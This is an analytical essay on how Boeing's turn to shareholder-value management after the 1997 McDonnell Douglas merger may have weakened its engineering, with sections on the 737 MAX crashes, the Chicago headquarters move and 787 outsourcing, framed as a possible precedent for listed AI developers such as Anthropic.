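# Boeing's turn to shareholder-value management as a precedent for safety-critical firms

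## Boeing, shareholder-value management and what is in dispute

Boeing, founded in 1916, is an American manufacturer of passenger jets, military aircraft and space systems. It is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and employed about 182,000 people at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual filing to the US securities regulator. Its only competitor of similar size in large passenger jets is the European manufacturer Airbus. Airbus delivered 793 aircraft in 2025 and Boeing 600, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Boeing ξεπερνά την Airbus σε παραγγελίες για πρώτη φορά*, though Boeing won more orders that year for the first time since 2018. Chinese manufacturers are entering the market, but for now an airline unhappy with either company has little choice except the other. Losing a customer also hurts Boeing slowly because its backlog is so long. Boeing (2026)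 reported more than 6,300 commercial aircraft in its backlog at the end of September 2026, over ten years' work at the 2025 delivery rate.

The 737, Boeing's narrow-body (single-aisle) jet, dates from the 1960s. Its current generation, the 737 MAX, is an updated design with new engines. The MAX 8 typically seats 160 to 180 passengers, and the MAX 10, the largest version, seats 185 to 210. Boeing depends on this family. MAXs made up 363 of the 475 commercial aircraft it delivered in the first nine months of 2026, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Won’t Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says*.

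Two MAX 8s crashed, one off the coast of Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down. People have argued ever since about why a company with Boeing's record put such an aircraft into service. The best-known answer, the financialization explanation, is that Boeing began to put its shareholders' returns first after merging with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and that this weakened its engineering and led to the crashes. *The forces behind Boeing's long descent* (Catchpole, 2020), written for the business magazine *Fortune*, sets out a typical version.

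The main dates are these:

- December 1996: Boeing and McDonnell Douglas agree to merge. Boeing's *Joint Proxy Statement/Prospectus* dates the agreement to 14 December. The companies announced it the next day, and CNNfn's *Boeing, MD to merge* (1996) gave its value as $13.3 billion.
- 1 August 1997: The merger takes effect, two days after the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997) cleared it. Boeing (1997) now put the value at $16.3 billion; it was paying in its own shares, so the price moved with them. Boeing's Phil Condit leads the combined firm, with Harry Stonecipher of McDonnell Douglas as president.
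- 2011: Boeing decides to fit new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft.
- 2013: Boeing resumes buying back its own shares, after a pause during the troubles of its 787 wide-body jet.
- 2018 and 2019: The two MAX 8s crash.
- 2020: Congress passes the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires more documentation of safety assessments and closer evaluation of human factors, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) explains.
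- January 2024: A panel blows out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responds with a cap on MAX production of 38 a month, which it raised to 42 in October 2025, according to The Independent's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*.
- August and October 2026: The FAA approves the MAX 7 and then the MAX 10, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled the larger jet. Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10s in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

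### What shareholder-value management means

Under shareholder-value management, managers judge decisions by the returns they bring to shareholders, as cash and a higher share price. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor of Columbia Law School, writing in Social Europe's *Will Boeing crash ‘shareholder value’?*, says that maximising these returns has been the overriding objective of corporate governance for half a century, above all in the United States and Britain. The approach appeals because it gives boards a single measure to hold managers to, while a board that weighs wages, research, safety and profit against one another can excuse almost any result. Pistor argues that running a company is too complicated for a single measure, because executives have to balance those aims every day. She adds that an investor who owns a little of many companies will sell out of a troubled one sooner than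 help to repair it.

A firm can be listed on a stock exchange without being managed for shareholder value. Boeing had public shareholders before 1997 but, by Catchpole's account, had largely avoided buying back its shares.

Boeing made a net profit of $2.2 billion in 2025, but it also reported a $9.6 billion gain from selling a digital-services business and a $7.1 billion operating loss in its commercial aircraft division (Boeing, 2026). We can learn very little from the profit figure alone about how the aircraft business was doing, and nothing about the rule its managers followed.

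The hardest distinction to draw is between shareholder-value management and short-sightedness. In principle, a share price reflects profits decades away, so a manager who cared only for shareholders would have good reason to pay for a new aircraft that will sell for thirty years, and very good reason to fear a crash. Catchpole reported that by January 2020 the MAX crisis had cost Boeing more than $9 billion and could easily cost twice that. A defender of shareholder value can therefore say that Boeing's managers failed to deliver it. Pistor would reply that practice departs from this principle because of how executives are paid. She writes that they took up the idea because stock options and bonuses let them share in the payouts, and that those rewards often bear little relation to how the company performs.

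### Four financial terms

A dividend is a set amount of cash per share that a company pays to the holders of a class of stock. A buyback is a company's purchase of its own shares, which returns cash to the shareholders who sell and raises earnings per share for those who keep their stock.

JoVE's *Stock repurchases* illustrates this with an imaginary firm, Pixel Corporation, which has 10,000 shares at $100 each and earns $200,000 a year, or $20 a share. Suppose Pixel buys back 1,000 shares at that price, for $100,000. The same $200,000 of profit now spreads over 9,000 shares, so earnings per share rise to $22.22, an increase of 11 percent. Pixel has sold nothing more and made nothing better. (The sum assumes that the $100,000 was earning nothing while it sat in the bank.)

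The buyback has not yet made anyone richer. Pixel was worth $1 million and spent $100,000 on buying back shares, so each of the remaining 9,000 is still worth $100. The price rises to $111 only if investors keep paying five times earnings. An executive whose bonus depends on earnings per share gains either way. Critics also worry, as Charles Schwab's *How Stock Buybacks Work and Why They Matter* mentions, that the cash might otherwise have gone to research or to employees. That matters more if the firm had something good to spend it on, as an aircraft manufacturer with an ageing product plausibly did.

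Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after spending on property, plant and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, Boeing's operations brought in $1,496 million and it spent $1,032 million on these assets, leaving $464 million. Boeing's management uses the figure to show investors how much cash is available for shareholders, debt repayment and acquisitions, but the company cautions that some of this cash must go to repay maturing debt.

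Research spending reduces operating cash, from which free cash flow is calculated, so a firm that cancels a research project raises its free cash flow at once. The harm comes years later, when the firm lacks the product that the research would have led to. Customers' advance payments also raise free cash flow. Boeing (2026) reported that they added $4.7 billion to its operating cash in the first half of 2026, though growing inventories absorbed most of it. An aircraft can therefore produce money for shareholders before airlines receive it, and Catchpole says that down payments on the MAX helped to pay for Boeing's buybacks. Boeing is in no position to do the same in 2026. Its cash-flow statement for the first half of the year lists no buybacks, and the only dividends are $172 million on preferred stock, whose holders receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do.

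Return on net assets is profit divided by the assets that earn it. A firm that earns 10 on assets of 100 has a return of 10 percent. If it sells a plant that accounted for 40 of the assets and 2 of the profit, and pays the proceeds to its shareholders, it then earns 8 on assets of 60. Its return rises to 13.3 percent even though its profit falls by a fifth.

| | Profit | Assets | Return on net assets |
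|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| After the sale | 8 | 60 | 13.3% |
| After a new project earning 5 on 40 | 13 | 100 | 13.0% |

The sale may have been sensible, since the plant returned only 5 percent and the shareholders may well find a better use for the 40. But the ratio would improve just as much if the plant had also trained the firm's engineers or caught other plants' mistakes, because neither appears in the plant's own profit.

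The last row of the table is more worrying for a company that has to keep designing aircraft. It shows a new project, proposed after the sale, that would earn 5 on assets of 40, a return of 12.5 percent. Profit would rise to 13, higher than at the start, but the ratio would fall from 13.3 to 13 percent. A manager whose pay depended on the ratio would therefore have a reason to reject the project.

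### Type certification and delegation

An American manufacturer needs the FAA to approve the design of a new model, or a new version of an old one, before it enters service. This approval is called type certification. The amended type certificate for the MAX 7 "confirms the aircraft complies with all applicable design and safety requirements" (FAA, 2026). A separate document, the Production Limitation Record, authorises the manufacturer to build the aircraft (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026), and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under delegation, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do some of this work on its behalf. The share it does itself varies. On the MAX 7, the agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and warnings to the crew.

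The self-certification in Travel Extra's *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX* (2026) is the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The FAA took this power from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's issued the certificates in alternate weeks, according to The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Boeing regained the full power on 20 July 2026, after eight months of data showed similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026).

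None of that settles anything about MCAS, because an aircraft built exactly to a dangerous design will still pass a check on how well the factory built it. The relevant issue for the crashes is delegation in type certification, where employees paid by Boeing make findings for the regulator. A change in Boeing's priorities can therefore influence the people whose job is to catch the effects of that change.

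### The four claims

People who cite Boeing as a warning to AI companies are making four claims at once:

1. Boeing's priorities changed after the merger, away from engineering and towards shareholder returns.
2. The change weakened its safety work, meaning the testing, the design review and the handling of reported hazards.
3. The weakened safety work caused the two MAX crashes.
4. A listed AI developer would go the same way.

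Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Executives' speeches, pay plans and buyback records can be strong evidence that priorities changed, but they don't show what happened in a test laboratory. That requires internal records of the tests managers cut, the warnings engineers gave and what became of those warnings. Linking these to the crashes requires tracing their effect on particular decisions about MCAS. A prediction about AI developers requires evidence from other companies, since one case can't show how often financial pressure ends this way.

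The doubts about each step also compound. As an illustration, someone might think it 80 percent likely that Boeing's priorities changed, 80 percent likely that safety work suffered if they did, and 80 percent likely that the crashes resulted if it suffered. That person should put the whole financialization explanation at about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is much less confident than most writing on Boeing sounds. The claim about AI developers doesn't depend entirely on this explanation, however. If the crashes had some other cause, financial pressure might still weaken safety work in other industries, but the case would then have to rest on evidence from those industries.

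Catchpole and Pistor accept the Boeing claims, though Catchpole hedges on the crashes, writing that the shareholder-centred mentality "perhaps is partly to blame". Boeing declined to comment for his article. In its latest annual filing, the company reports progress in a "culture transformation", conceding that its old habits needed changing but not saying where they came from.

Scott Hamilton, who heads the aviation consultancy Leeham Co., emphasizes a different cause. He told Catchpole that Boeing had botched the 787 so badly that it was forced in 2011 to choose new engines for the 737 over a new aircraft. Catchpole traces the 787's problems to cost-cutting as well, so the two explanations overlap. Competition from Airbus, deadline pressure or a weak regulator would be more independent of the shareholder explanation, since any of them could affect a company that had never bought back shares.

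The most prominent doubter that the precedent applies to AI is Dario Amodei, who has an interest in the answer as chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). He promised that day that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's voting arrangements are a better reason for doubt than his promise. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so public shareholders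 cannot outvote them. That protects the company against an investor revolt, but in Catchpole's account, executives brought the new priorities to Boeing without one.

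## The merger, the General Electric managers and the move to Chicago

The executives Catchpole blames came mostly from McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing had just bought. Their critics begin with how little Boeing seemed to care about financial returns before the merger. Kay (2003), in *Boeing and a dramatic change of direction*, retells a story about the 747 jumbo jet, the company's largest and riskiest project. A non-executive director asked what return Boeing expected on it. Managers rebuffed him, and he put his head on the table and muttered that they didn't even know. Boeing came close to bankruptcy before the 747 went on to make a great deal of money.

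In *Boeing VS. Boeing*, an article for *Fortune*, Useem (2000) described the company as "less a business than an association of engineers". He was writing eighteen years before the first 737 MAX crash, so hindsight can't have shaped his account. People at Boeing were already arguing about whether the company had lost its way. For the first time since the start of the jet age, it had no plans for an all-new aircraft, and engineers were emailing Phil Condit, the chief executive, to tell him the company was doomed.

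### How managers from the acquired firm came to lead the buyer

McDonnell Douglas's share price had quadrupled under its chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, partly because he cut costs, but the company was not doing well as an aircraft manufacturer. The Pentagon had just eliminated it from the competition to build the Joint Strike Fighter, and years of underinvestment had left its airliners a poor third behind Boeing's and Airbus's. After the merger, Boeing took a $1.4 billion charge to close most of the airliner production lines it had acquired. Stonecipher nonetheless became president of the combined company, second only to Condit, and people in Seattle joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. Dick Albrecht, a former Boeing executive vice president, told Useem he was surprised that "a guy running a failing company ended up with so much power".

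A production crisis that the old Boeing had caused does much more than his title to explain that power. Ron Woodard, who ran the airliner division, had discounted heavily in pursuit of 67 percent of the market. Boeing then tried to double its production rate while replacing its system for tracking parts. In October 1997, two months after the merger took effect, it had to stop the 737 and 747 lines for 25 days. It lost $178 million that year, its first annual loss in half a century.

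In August 1998, after harsh criticism from Wall Street analysts, Condit told the division's managers, with tears in his eyes, that he would never suffer such humiliation again. After he left the room, Stonecipher warned them that others would take their jobs if nothing improved. Weeks later, at Stonecipher's urging, Condit replaced Woodard with Alan Mulally, an engineer, and removed several other senior managers. Useem called it the first major management shake-up in Boeing's eight decades. Stonecipher then recruited a new finance chief, Debby Hopkins, from General Motors. When she left after 16 months, the job went to Mike Sears, a McDonnell Douglas veteran with no direct experience in finance.

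Employees remember similar things happening lower in the company. Crosscut's *Signs of turbulence at Boeing existed long before the 737 Max tragedies* (2019) mentions a Boeing middle manager who took early retirement after the company put a McDonnell supervisor above him. It also says that McDonnell managers took charge of Boeing's bid for the Joint Strike Fighter, the contest their own company had just lost.

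Condit was a willing partner, though some employees pictured him as a captive. He wanted a blunter colleague to make up for his own dislike of conflict, and he told Useem, "I don't believe I could have done it without someone like Harry." Kay quotes him on his plan for a "value-based environment" in which unit cost, return on investment and shareholder return would be "the measures by which you'll be judged". That is very close to a definition of shareholder-value management, and it came from an engineer who had worked at Boeing since 1965 and had led the development of the 777 wide-body jet.

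### The margin target and the remark of 2004

Stonecipher pushed Boeing to earn an after-tax profit of 7 percent of its sales, which according to Catchpole it had not managed since the 1970s. That meant about $3.5 billion a year on annual sales of about $50 billion. Buybacks became central to Boeing's strategy within a year of the merger. In Boeing's *Message to Shareholders*, published with the annual report for 2000, Condit and Stonecipher described an "extraordinary opportunity to increase operating margins" over the next three to five years.

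A margin target changes which sales a company considers worthwhile. Stonecipher had said at McDonnell Douglas that he would rather sell ten aircraft and make a million dollars than sell a hundred and make a thousand. That made sense after Woodard's discounts. But a company can also raise its margin, like its free cash flow, by delaying development of its next aircraft.

Some of what Stonecipher's critics called finance was basic competence in running a factory. When he arrived, changing one part on a 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages of drawings, and about 30 percent of drawings had a part with the wrong number. Often not knowing which part went where was arguably a safety problem as well as a cost problem. Nobody at the 737 factory could tell him how much money was tied up in a fuselage on the floor. By 2000, Boeing had cut the labour in each new 737 from as much as 30,000 hours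 to 6,500, and the airliner division's operating margin had risen from 4.2 to 8.9 percent in a year.

Stonecipher retired in 2002. Knowledge at Wharton recounts that the board brought him back as chief executive in December 2003 to restore order after contracting scandals had damaged Boeing's standing with the Pentagon. A few months later, in the remark his critics quote most, he told the *Chicago Tribune* that he had changed Boeing's culture on purpose, so that the company would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

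Many writers quote only the first part of Stonecipher's remark. He went on to say that Boeing *was* a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. The full remark is milder, but he was still claiming to have changed the culture on purpose and for investors' sake. It is good evidence of what he intended but weaker evidence that he succeeded, because executives like to take credit for transformations and investors at the time approved of this one. *Stonecipher's style helps Boeing* (Carpenter, 2004) reported that the share price had risen 30 percent in the year after the scandals.

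Shareholders did badly over a longer period. Kay noted that Boeing's shares were worth 20 percent less when Condit resigned in 2003 than when he was appointed.

### What the General Electric school taught

Critics often trace Stonecipher's methods to General Electric (GE), the industrial conglomerate that Jack Welch ran from 1981 to 2001. Welch's stated goal was to make GE the world's most valuable company. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing sacrificed quality on the altar of shareholder value*, the columnist Nocera takes this to mean that the share price came first. People associate Welch with setting profit targets for each business and selling those that disappointed, and with giving investors earnings guidance and making a point of meeting it. They also associate him with moving work to outside suppliers and having managers rank their staff so that GE could dismiss those at the bottom.

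Peter Robison, who reported on Boeing for Bloomberg from 1998, argues in *Flying Blind* (2021; extract published by WTTW) that Boeing borrowed this approach, which he sums up as "anti-union, regulation-light, outsourcing-heavy". His best example is Stonecipher, who had spent 26 years in GE's aircraft-engine business, although by Nocera's count only seven of them were under Welch. Stonecipher built a training centre for managers outside St. Louis, modelled on GE's at Crotonville, and chose everything down to the bathroom tiles. In one of its two-week courses, a business simulation, Condit would play a Wall Street analyst and harshly criticise the trainees' earnings. Boeing also followed GE into selling maintenance and other services. It had previously given its engineering drawings to outside repair firms for free.

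Hopkins, who did the most to teach Boeing's managers the financial side of the business, came from General Motors. At a retreat in 1999 she explained "managing for value", including economic profit (what remains after a charge for the capital a business uses) and return on assets. Her charts showed which programmes created value by this measure and which destroyed it. Several of Boeing's parts factories were destroying value, and the company soon planned to sell or consolidate them. GE practised this sort of unit-by-unit profit accounting, but by 1999 managers could learn it in many places.

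James McNerney, another of Welch's managers, became chief executive in 2005 after a scandal over Stonecipher's affair with an employee ended his career. The board passed over Mulally, who left the following year to run Ford. McNerney then chose Scott Carson to head the airliner division. Carson had spent his career at Boeing, but as a salesman. Catchpole writes that McNerney put profit margins first, as Stonecipher had.

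David Calhoun, the third GE veteran, fits this account less well because he became chief executive only in 2020, after both crashes, though he had sat on the board since 2009. His predecessor, Dennis Muilenburg, increased the buybacks, although he was an engineer who had joined Boeing as a college intern. Training at GE may help explain where some of Boeing's methods came from, but executives could use those methods without it.

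### The strike and the new headquarters

In February 2000 the engineers' union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace, began the first major strike in its 56-year history. The union, which had long behaved more like a debating society than a trade union, stayed out for 40 days and delayed at least 50 aircraft. "We were fighting to save Boeing," said Charles Bofferding, one of its leaders. Stan Sorscher, a Boeing physicist who negotiated for the union, told Useem that the "sense of destiny has dropped precipitously". According to Robison, a federal mediator who handled the strike privately described the merger as "hunter killer assassins" meeting Boy Scouts.

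The strike was partly about benefits, and union leaders have an obvious interest in presenting such a dispute as a fight for the company's soul. But Boeing's own staff surveys also showed growing discontent. The share of employees who rated it positively as a place to work, compared with other companies, fell from 61 to 39 percent in two years. The strike doesn't show whether safety had suffered. The strikers wanted respect, more exciting work and a new aircraft to build, and none of the grievances Useem listed was about unsafe aircraft.

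A year later Boeing decided to move its headquarters out of Seattle, where it had designed and built airliners for decades. Boeing (2001) announced a smaller corporate centre "focused on shareholder value", which would keep fewer than half of the thousand headquarters staff then in Seattle. Condit wanted it close to customers and the financial community "but separate from our existing operations". The company chose Chicago on 10 May (*Boeing's new headquarters*, The Seattle Times, 2001).

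He had a case for the move, because Boeing was no longer only an airliner company and about 60 percent of its staff worked outside Washington state. News On 6's *Dallas area could land Boeing* quotes him as saying that while headquarters sat "side by side with commercial airplanes", people would assume that airliners were Boeing's business. He also said that with headquarters near a main business, "the corporate center is inevitably drawn into day-to-day business operations".

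That sentence is central to *How Boeing Lost Its Bearings* (Useem, 2019), an essay for *The Atlantic* that traces the MAX crashes back to the move. Useem argues that the isolation was deliberate and harmful. Executives who had kept running into outspoken engineers around Seattle would now be 1,700 miles from the nearest airliner assembly plant and would have to judge the business from reports. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, told Useem that engineers with doubts about a design used to be able to raise them comfortably with a fellow engineer. After the move, they would have to call a distant manager with a reputation for wanting to take away their pensions.

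At first, the distance between Chicago and Seattle mattered less than it might seem. The announcement of the move also made Mulally chief executive of the airliner division and gave him more freedom to run it from Seattle. When Boeing was planning the aircraft that became the 787, a local columnist pointed out in HeraldNet's *New chief key to Boeing's future* that all the work was being done around Seattle and none in Chicago. Engineers worried about a wing still had an engineer in charge nearby. Useem partly concedes this, writing that the arrangement might have worked if an experienced engineer had kept running the airliner business. On that reading, Mulally's departure in 2006 did more damage than the move.

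### How new priorities could silence engineers

If these decisions weakened engineering, they did so indirectly, beginning with promotions, since none of them required anyone to design an unsafe aircraft. Boeing removed the managers whom Wall Street blamed, gave the finance job to two outsiders in a row and sent its managers to a training centre where they practised defending their earnings. An ambitious employee could infer that the company now rewarded financial results.

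The people who rise this way then decide what to measure. Every Thursday from eight in the morning until six, Mulally and his managers went through a colour-coded spreadsheet of costs, inventory, overtime and defects. They were therefore still tracking quality, but a defect count mostly covers parts that don't match the drawing and won't reveal an error in the drawing itself. An engineer has to point that out, and a doubt about a design has no obvious column in a spreadsheet until somebody has turned it into a cost or a delay. This matters more when senior managers rely on such reports instead of conversation, and executives in Chicago had fewer chances for conversation.

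Whether an engineer raises a concern depends partly on what happened to the last person who raised one. *Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010) describes a "culture of fear, distrust and silence" that emerged around the time of the merger. In 1998 Stonecipher told employees to stop behaving like a family and become a team, and said that anyone who didn't perform would not stay on it. Employees later warned that Boeing was handing too much of the 787 to suppliers, but their warnings had no effect. By 2010 Boeing had acknowledged that employees were sometimes reluctant to speak up or ask for help.

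Layoffs probably made this worse. Boeing had always laid off workers in bad years, but Leon Grunberg, one of the researchers, says that layoffs became part of the business strategy after the merger. Employees who could lose their jobs even when the company was doing well had another reason to keep quiet.

Boeing wasn't especially open before the merger either. It kept cost figures from its own line managers, and its finance chief, Boyd Givan, was notoriously secretive. In the most famous story about him, which he denied, he answered colleagues' requests for basic figures with "Tell them not to worry". For a loss of openness to have affected safety, engineers who had argued freely about aircraft would have had to become less willing to do so.

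### How far to trust the evidence

The best systematic evidence comes from the same researchers, whose work was funded by the National Institutes of Health, according to the University of Puget Sound. According to Northwest Labor Press' *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011), they mailed surveys in four waves over ten years to about 5,000 employees, chosen at random from more than 80,000 around Seattle, and held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups. Because they began in 1996, they had measurements from before the merger, which almost nobody else writing about Boeing's culture has.

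The four researchers found that employees became less committed to the company and more disenchanted with it. After allowing for age and earlier health, they also found higher blood pressure and more depression among those who stayed than among those who left, though Sarah Moore, one of the four, cautions that causes are hard to prove. Low morale and stress make employees less likely to speak up, but the researchers didn't test aircraft or count ignored warnings. They had no second manufacturer for comparison, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the merger from those of the layoffs, the outsourcing and the rise of Airbus, which affected the same people in the same years. The same surveys show morale recovering as the 787 programme got going.

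Boeing's announcements are better evidence of what its managers wanted than people's later recollections. The company said publicly that it was transforming itself to create value for shareholders. Useem's 2000 article is nearly as useful, because he interviewed both camps at the time. His 2019 essay draws on many of the same interviews, so the two shouldn't count as independent sources.

Later recollections deserve more caution. Grunberg and Moore quote a technical worker with 35 years at Boeing who blamed some of the company's "dumbest decisions" on the merger, but he was speaking in 2012, after the 787 had run into serious problems. Writers retelling the story also get details wrong. Nocera says the share price quadrupled during Stonecipher's time at Boeing, while Useem says it did so during his time at McDonnell Douglas. Greenberg and colleagues call him Boeing's chief executive in 1997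 and 1998, when he was its president.

Dominic Gates, the aerospace reporter of *The Seattle Times*, has written about the decline of production safety standards, which bears more directly on the crashes than morale does. He traces the decline back at least to the merger, according to *Boeing's Decline Traced to Decades of Catering to Shareholders Above All Others*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. That starting date is the part of his account most open to challenge.

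### The merger or the stock market?

The merger took effect during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s, so the boom, rather than the merger, may have changed Boeing. Many companies with no connection to Stonecipher were also turning to shareholder-value management. According to *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline* (McMillan, 2024), American companies as a whole began to spend more on buybacks than on dividends in 1997. In the same year the Business Roundtable, which lobbies for the largest American corporations, declared that a company's first duty was to its shareholders.

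The boom affected Boeing mainly because the company missed out on it. Its shares stayed well below their peak for three years while technology stocks soared. In 1998 Stonecipher told Seattle's Rotary Club that he was embarrassed to see Boeing worth a quarter as much as its neighbour Microsoft. Investors were putting the same pressure on Condit, who understood it without anyone from McDonnell Douglas explaining it.

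But the boom does not fully explain the shift in Boeing's priorities, which did not reverse after technology shares collapsed in 2000. Boeing announced its headquarters "focused on shareholder value" a year after the market peaked, and Stonecipher made his remark about culture three years after that.

Some historians date Boeing's turn to shareholder value to before the merger. *'Running It Like a Business'*, a paper for the Business History Conference, dates it to the early 1990s and attributes it to the growing share of top managers' pay that came as stock, an argument close to that of the economist William Lazonick. Greenberg and colleagues write that the industry knew Boeing as an engineers' company "until the late 1980s", before airline deregulation had made its customers much more sensitive to price. If these accounts are right, the merger sped up a change that was already under way.

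By 1997 shareholder-value ideas were available to any large American company, and Boeing's production crisis seems to have given its leaders a reason to adopt them. The merger brought in Stonecipher, who probably pushed harder for them than Condit would have alone. His influence matters to other companies because, if it was decisive, a firm can protect itself by being careful about whom it promotes. But if investors' expectations would have changed Boeing anyway, a company still run by its own engineers is also at risk.

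## Outsourcing the 787

The engineers who went on strike in 2000 wanted a new aircraft to build, and within three years Boeing was planning one. The 787 Dreamliner, first called the 7E7, is a wide-body jet with a fuselage and wings made largely of carbon-fibre composite instead of aluminium. Boeing expected it to burn 20 percent less fuel than aircraft of a similar size. Boeing also expected other companies to design much of the aircraft and help pay for it.

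In 2003, suppliers already accounted for about 64 percent of the value of Boeing's current models, and engines made up about half of that, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). For the 787, Boeing wanted more "risk-sharing partners", suppliers that would pay to develop a whole section of the aircraft and earn the money back as the aircraft sold. Dan Becker, a Boeing vice president, said the company wanted to "dramatically reduce the cost of introducing an airplane". Another executive estimated that Boeing would need half as many engineers as it had used on the 777.

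*A wing and a prayer*, a Reuters special report (Peterson, 2011), describes a supply chain of about 50 partners. Mitsubishi of Japan built the wing, a part Boeing had never before let another company design and make. Kawasaki and Spirit AeroSystems made the forward fuselage, Alenia of Italy made the centre, and Vought, an American firm, made the rear. Boeing made the tail fin and assembled the sections.

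This arrangement suited a company that judged itself by return on net assets. In The Lean Thinker's *Boeing* (2024), a former employee recalls Boeing telling its managers at a class in early 1999 that this ratio would "drive all decisions". A wing factory that Mitsubishi pays for is not among Boeing's assets, so the ratio can rise even though Boeing gives up the profit on the wing.

It is less clear whether the ratio led Boeing to this plan. Becker had other reasons. Airlines were buying few aircraft after the attacks of September 2001, so Boeing wanted to spend less up front. It also sold 70 percent of its products abroad, and some foreign customers asked for a share of the work as a condition of buying. The analyst Richard Aboulafia gave Peterson an explanation closer to the shareholder one. He said the executives who had come from McDonnell Douglas "did not want to make a big investment",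 and that Alan Mulally, who ran the airliner division, could get a new aircraft launched only by sharing the cost. If Aboulafia is right, financial priorities shaped the 787 even if no one calculated the ratio.

### Hart-Smith's warning

L. J. Hart-Smith's *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001) warned Boeing that it was outsourcing too much, two years before the company named the Dreamliner. Hart-Smith was an expert on aircraft joints and held Boeing's highest engineering rank. He had come from McDonnell Douglas, where he joined the Douglas Aircraft division in 1968, which complicates the story of McDonnell Douglas financiers taking control from Boeing's engineers. He believed that Douglas had ruined itself by outsourcing its DC-10 airliner and didn't want Boeing to do the same.

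Hart-Smith argued first that a company that hands work to a supplier also hands over the profit on that work. It may keep only the tasks with the best margins, but those tasks can be too small to sustain it. He compared a 5 percent profit on a quarter of the work with a 15 percent profit on 2 percent of it. On an aircraft with $100 million of work in it, the first comes to $1.25 million and the second to $300,000, about a quarter as much despite triple the margin.

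The assembler, however, still bears the cost of mistakes. A supplier with a well-written contract has a guaranteed margin, but the assembler can't charge airlines more than the market will bear. If one supplier stops delivering, the production line stops and the assembler owes penalties to all the others, so it has to rescue suppliers in trouble. Hart-Smith added that if the only supplier of a part ran into problems it couldn't solve, the assembler would probably have to buy it.

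Outsourcing also creates work for the assembler, which has to write specifications precise enough for a contract, transport the parts, station its own inspectors and engineers at the supplier's factory, and repair whatever doesn't fit. Hart-Smith pointed out that accountants recorded these costs as overhead on the work the company still did itself. That made the remaining work look expensive, so managers outsourced more of it. He imagined this continuing until only the sales department was left, carrying the entire company's overhead, and managers outsourced that too because it cost too much.

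By then the company has lost the cash it needs to develop its next aircraft and the factories where its engineers learned how to design one. Eventually it may not have anyone who can write a good specification.

Hart-Smith thought return on net assets was a reasonable goal but a terrible way to measure performance, because it rewarded managers for selling assets. He thought aircraft manufacturers should still outsource some work, buying engines and electronics from specialists and precision parts from firms with better machines and spare capacity to run them. He also wanted Boeing to work out the minimum it had to make itself and never go below that.

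Employees emailed the paper around the company and posted it on factory noticeboards. An analyst at Deutsche Bank called it "more of a rant than anything", according to The Seattle Times. Becker said Boeing would keep its "core intellectual capabilities".

Hart-Smith's paper is about money. He predicted lower profits and fewer new aircraft, and did not mention crashes. He argued that a ratio popular on Wall Street would hurt the company that used it, so shareholders had as much reason as engineers to listen.

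### Delays, buyouts and cost

Boeing planned to fly the 787 for the first time in August 2007 and deliver the first one in May 2008. The plane first flew on 15 December 2009. In January 2011 Boeing announced its seventh delay, which moved the first delivery to the third quarter of that year, more than three years late.

Supplier problems contributed to at least three of the first four delays that Peterson lists. A 58-day strike by Boeing's machinists contributed to one of them, a faulty side panel caused another, and a late Rolls-Royce engine caused the sixth. An electrical fire on a test aircraft, which Boeing blamed on debris in an equipment cabinet, then stopped flight tests for several weeks in late 2010.

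In the factory, small problems took longer to fix. Daniel Swank, a technician who had worked on the 777, told Peterson that engineers used to be in the same building and could deal with problems as they arose. On the 787, he once ran out of a washer, had to fill out paperwork to order one from the outside supplier, and waited a day for it.

Senior managers also seem to have known too little about the state of the aircraft. When Boeing first showed the 787 to the public, James McNerney, the chief executive, said it would fly within two months. It took more than two years. In *December 2010 Letter*, Aboulafia (2010) inferred that McNerney had no contact with the engineers working on the plane, since he would hardly have staked his reputation on a lie. This is a guess about what McNerney knew, but it fits the earlier worry that executives in Chicago would depend too much on reports.

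Boeing then began buying the suppliers' plants, as Hart-Smith had predicted. In the spring of 2008 it bought a half share in Global Aeronautica, a fuselage plant in South Carolina, and McNerney said Boeing would consider doing the same elsewhere, according to The Herald's *Boeing defends 787's outsourcing*. In 2009 Boeing paid $580 million for Vought's South Carolina operations, which made the rear fuselage, and it later bought the other half of Global Aeronautica from Alenia. The purchases left Boeing owning some of the assets that the original plan had kept off its books.

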